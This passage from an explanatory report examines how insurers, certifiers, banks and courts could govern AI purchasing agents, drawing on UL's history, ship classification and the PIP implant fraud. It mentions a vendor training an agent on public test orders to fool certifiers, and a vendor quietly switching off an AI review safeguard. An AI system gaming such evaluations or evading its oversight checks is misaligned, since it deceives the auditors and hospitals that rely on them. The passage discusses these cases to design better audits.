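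Local law then extended the standards to people who had no dealings with an insurer. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, UL helped the insurers' board develop building codes, according to the encyclopedia article *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. CSIS notes that these model codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. Insurers gave governments a reason to adopt the codes by grading how strictly each community enforced its code and setting premiums accordingly. Federal workplace rules later generally required employers to use electrical equipment that a recognised laboratory has certified.

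Courts became involved after the standards were well established. They have usually treated a UL listing as evidence that a product was safe, not as proof, which matches what Hurwitz and Lu found for standards in general. UL itself could also be sued over a listing. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware let a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher pursue a negligence claim against UL, which had approved the design.

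This history fits the rankings fairly well, since insurers moved early and legislation gave the standards their broad reach. The process also took decades. *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (Schulte, 2011) records that by 1912, 18 years after the first test, the president of the insurers' board could report that UL's work was still growing and that a new building was nearly complete.

UL was also willing to refuse a whole class of products. It listed no electric flat iron until 1926, when it tested one with an automatic temperature control. A new AI certifier that depends on vendors' fees would lose income if it refused every AI purchasing agent until somebody built a safe one.

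AI insurers may also have less reason to persist than fire insurers did. Once most buildings had wiring, a fire policy that excluded electrical fires would have been hard to sell, but an insurer today can exclude AI and still cover the rest of a business. It is also unclear how many fires UL prevented, because much of the history comes from UL and its successors, and wiring, building materials and fire brigades all improved over the same period.

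### Shipping: the routes support one another

A classification society is a private organisation that inspects ships' hulls and machinery against its own rules. The oldest, Lloyd's Register, grew out of the London coffee house where marine insurers met in the eighteenth century. Insurers still make classification a condition of liability cover, called protection and indemnity (P&I) insurance, which pays for oil spills, collisions, damage to ports and injuries. According to CSIS, a ship needs this insurance to dock at nearly all the world's major oil facilities.

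A shipowner who loses classification can lose insurance, and with it access to ports. Lenders and the companies that hire ships usually ask for proof of both too. Many governments also let classification societies carry out legally required safety inspections, so one private inspection has consequences through all the routes at once.

Shipping is only a partial example of order without a treaty, because international conventions set minimum safety rules and require oil tankers to carry insurance for spills. But private organisations do much of the inspecting and most of the insuring, so they largely decide which ships can trade.

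In 2012, the United States and its European allies used this dependence against Iran by cutting off liability insurance for ships that carried its oil. Tankers could not unload without cover, so most owners refused new Iranian cargoes. The US government estimated that Iran exported about 2.5 million barrels of oil a day in 2011 and 1.5 million in 2012. The EU also stopped buying Iranian oil that year and the United States restricted payments, so the loss of insurance does not explain the whole fall. Japan kept importing Iranian oil because its government guaranteed up to $7.6 billion of liability per tanker.

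Later sanctions, especially those on Russian oil, led many more ships to operate outside the system. S&P Global counted 591 tankers that had broken sanctions or were at high risk of doing so in April 2024, and 940 in May 2025. The share without P&I cover rose from 60% to 82%, or from about 355 tankers to about 770.

Other counts are similar, though they use different definitions. (Re)in Asia's *IUMI 2025* (2025) put this "dark fleet" at 978 oil tankers, or 18.5% of the world market. Freight News' *Shadow tanker fleet expands* counted 977 larger tankers alone, or 17.3% of ships that size. Nobody knows exactly how many are uninsured. The Kyiv School of Economics (2025) searched 42 public databases and identified a P&I insurer for 8,935 of the world's roughly 14,000 tankers, or 63.5%. Some of the others may have an insurer that does not publish its customers' names.

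The people most at risk never chose to deal with these ships. According to Freight News, tankers in the fleet average 20.2 years old, compared with 15 for the mainstream fleet. (Re)in Asia reports that 94% of the fleet's new owners since 2022 have only one ship. If such a ship spills oil, a fishing village may find that the owner has no insurer and no property except the wreck.

Governments have begun to intervene directly. *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, reports that several European countries now check tankers' insurance in the Baltic and North Seas. These countries detained more than a dozen tankers in EU waters in 2025 and 2026. Lloyd's List's *The shadow fleet — and all its risks — will persist* still predicts that the fleet will survive even if there is peace in Ukraine.

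The shipping case suggests that a tightly connected system works well against one bad operator and less well against a large group. An owner whose ship fails inspection has few alternatives. Sanctions gave hundreds of owners the same reason to leave the system, and the oil had enough buyers to fund a parallel one. A standard that excluded careless AI vendors one at a time would probably not create a rival market, but one that excluded every model from a large country might.

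### How a status crosses a border without a treaty

Multinational buyers can spread a standard across borders through their contracts. Scott, in *Beyond Taxonomies of Private Authority in Transnational Regulation*, explains that these companies need parts from different countries to fit together, so they require all their suppliers to meet the same standards. Banks similarly trade derivatives on a standard agreement written by their international trade association. If the hospital group requires the same certificate at its sites in both countries, a supplier in a third country has to get it too. But Scott warns that enforcement through contracts is fairly opaque, so outsiders may not learn whether the hospital group ever checks.

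Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, could spread a standard faster. Trout and colleagues recommend that reinsurers encourage insurers to recognise certain AI standards, possibly as a minimum requirement for cover. A reinsurer with 50 client insurers in 20 countries could change the terms for all of them with one decision. Marine insurance already has this kind of reach. When insurers withdrew war-risk liability cover for the Strait of Hormuz on 5 March 2026, the withdrawal affected shipowners of every nationality.

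Certificates can also be accepted across borders because national accreditation bodies assess certifiers' competence, and many of these bodies accept each other's assessments. A hospital in one country can then rely on a certificate issued in another without investigating the certifier. TÜV Rheinland (2026), a German certifier with companies in about 50 countries, reports that it obtained accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in 2025.

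Regulators are often less willing to accept foreign certificates than businesses are. In 1998, the EU and the United States agreed to recognise each other's testing in several areas, including electrical safety. The electrical part never worked properly, and the EU suspended it within five years. Since they could not make recognition work for ordinary electrical products, they may also struggle to make it work for AI agents.

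A large market's rules can spread to other markets without anyone's agreement. Suppose the vendor would spend 40,000 dollars a year to meet European requirements in its other markets, or 70,000 to maintain a separate version for those markets (invented figures). It will sell the European version everywhere. Verbruggen (2019), in *Tort Liability for Standards Development in the United States and European Union*, makes the general point that a voluntary standard can become mandatory in practice if a firm cannot enter or compete in a market without it.

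This effect is weaker for software than for machinery, because software is easier to vary by country. If a separate version cost only 10,000 dollars a year, the vendor would keep two versions. It could also withhold its product from a market. For example, Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, released in 2024, excluded companies based in the EU.

In all these cases, it is mostly evidence that carries over to another jurisdiction, often without its legal consequences. A vendor that follows EN 18286 gets a presumption of conformity only in Europe, and an American court would not have to presume anything from the same audit.

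### Four checks or one?

Combining the routes should make it harder for a dangerous system to slip through, but only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose the hospital group, the insurer, the bank and a regulator each test the purchasing agent themselves, and each misses a dangerous agent 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all four miss it is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or 0.81%.

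Now suppose that all four simply ask for the same certificate, and that the certifier passes a dangerous agent 10% of the time. This certifier is much better than any of the four testers. But a dangerous agent will get past everyone at least 10% of the time, more than twelve times as often as before. (All these figures are invented.)

The vendor would have to pay for four separate tests or pass the cost on. If each tester also wrongly rejected 10% of safe agents, about 34% of safe agents would fail at least one test. A small vendor with a good product could spend years disputing a mistaken rejection.

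A reasonable compromise is to keep the common certificate and add one or two independent tests. If the bank adds its own test that misses 30% of dangerous agents, the share of them that passes every check falls from 10% to 3%. If the insurer does the same, the share falls to 0.9%, nearly as low as with four separate tests.

The bank and the certifier have to run separate tests that use different cases. If both use the same public set of trial orders, a vendor can train its agent on those orders and fool both. The bank should use its own cases, preferably drawn from payments that have gone wrong before.

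### The PIP breast implants

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with the CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the EU. To use the mark, PIP needed approval from a notified body, a certifier designated by a European government, and it chose TÜV Rheinland. Up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries received the implants, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*.

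From October 2002, PIP filled implants with an undeclared silicone gel. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that TÜV Rheinland checked the company 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach. French health inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. Health authorities recommended that women have the implants removed because they could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation.

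The evidence had been in PIP's purchasing records for years. Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, says that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from the database but had not falsified the figures for the approved gel. The auditors had checked the purchasing department. The appeal court found that a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud, because employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. Asking the supplier how much gel it had delivered would also have exposed the fraud.

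TÜV Rheinland replies that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. Its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) also stresses that the French criminal courts found TÜV Rheinland to be a victim of the fraud. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there are signs that a device may not comply, they must take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The French judges treated the gap between gel and implants as such a sign.

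French courts were slow to settle on this view. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but the Cour de cassation overturned that decision. In a different case, the same appeal court held the certifier liable and described its ruling as the first of its kind by an appeal court (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had not been vigilant enough, but cancelled the order to pay damages because the appeal court had contradicted itself by blaming the certifier for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began. The case went to a court in Lyon.

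Courts have awarded some women compensation from the certifier, TUV. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported awards to 13 women averaging 16,555 euros. In January 2024, a court ordered TUV to pay more than 10 million euros to 605 of 1,319 claimants, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings by the Cour de cassation that year confirming that the certifier could be liable.

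German courts, by contrast, dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023), which adds that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected them. The certificate had been valid across the EU, but whether a woman was compensated for its failure depended on where she sued.

Claimants pursued the certifier partly because PIP could not pay. PIP's insurance was capped at 3 million euros, or about 460 euros per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. A certifier may need insurance too. In 2025, TÜV Rheinland set aside 216 million euros for pending court cases and recorded claims on its insurers for the same amount. Its operating profit was 242 million. Those cases may not involve PIP, but a young AI certifier could hardly survive a bill of that size without insurance.

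Certifiers have faced liability in shipping too. In 2012, France's highest court upheld the criminal conviction of RINA, an Italian classification society. RINA had certified the tanker *Erika*, which broke up off Brittany in 1999 and polluted the coast. Such cases give certifiers a reason to inspect more carefully, but they also raise the price of certification and may drive some certifiers out of business.

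The PIP case also heavily influenced the EU's new rules for medical devices, according to Mezher (2017) in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*. Those rules require certifiers, known as notified bodies, to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. PIP used the undeclared gel for more than seven years, so under that minimum it might have faced only one such visit.

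An auditor could check the purchasing agent's records much as the French court wanted TÜV Rheinland to check PIP's. Suppose the vendor says a second AI model reviews every order. If the agent placed 50,000 orders last year and the AI company billed the vendor for only 5,000 reviews, the vendor must have switched the safeguard off for most orders. The auditor should get the bill directly from the AI company, without telling the vendor in advance.

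### After the agent loses its certificate

Suppose the AI company replaces the model behind the purchasing agent on 1 June. The certifier repeats its tests, finds that the agent now sometimes orders a similar item instead of the right one, and withdraws the certificate at noon the following Monday.

The bank reacts first, blocking payments at the agent's next request and letting it only read balances. One supplier updates its list of withdrawn certificates only on Sundays, so it keeps accepting the agent's orders for almost a week.

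The vendor reports the withdrawal that afternoon, as its contract requires. The hospital group suspends the agent at its main site and asks employees to place orders by hand. The vendor owes 60,000 dollars under the agreed-damages clause from the contract example if recertification takes 30 days. But nobody tells the group's site abroad until Thursday. On Wednesday, the agent there orders the wrong catheter from the slow supplier, on credit, and a patient is later injured.

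If the vendor's insurance policy makes certification a warranty under English law, the insurer will probably refuse to pay for this injury, because the agent had failed a test on choosing the right item. At the next renewal, the vendor may also have to pay the higher premium for uncertified agents.

Regulators may do nothing, and may not hear about the withdrawal, because no AI statute requires this agent to have a certificate. The vendor's nurse-ranking program is different, because the vendor would lose the European presumption of conformity for its procedures if an audit found that it no longer followed EN 18286. That presumption will matter from December 2027.

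Courts become involved only when the patient sues. The withdrawal notice would then be strong evidence that the vendor knew about the danger by Monday, and the patient's lawyers would also ask the hospital group why its second site was still using the agent on Wednesday. If the agent had placed the order on 3 June, the notice would be much less useful, and the lawyers would have to show that the vendor should have tested the new model before using it.

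The certifier could also have misread the test results, and the bank and the hospital group would have reacted in the same way and just as quickly. The vendor could ask for a correction, but its contract with the certifier might limit any compensation to the 60,000 dollar fee. The hospital could also run out of something important, because its employees have not ordered supplies by hand for a year. A system that can exclude an agent within minutes therefore needs an appeal that can be decided within days, and hospitals need a manual procedure that they have practised.

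The certifier could limit the damage by publishing the reason for a withdrawal in machine-readable form, so that the bank and the suppliers could respond to the specific problem rather than just to the missing certificate. A late audit might justify only a warning, while a failed test on choosing items would justify blocking all orders.

Suppose the agent passes a new test in July. The bank can let it make payments again within the hour. The hospital group may want an employee to approve its orders for a few weeks, and the insurer will ask about the lapse at renewal. The patient's lawyers can still use the notice, because the new certificate does not change what the vendor knew in June.
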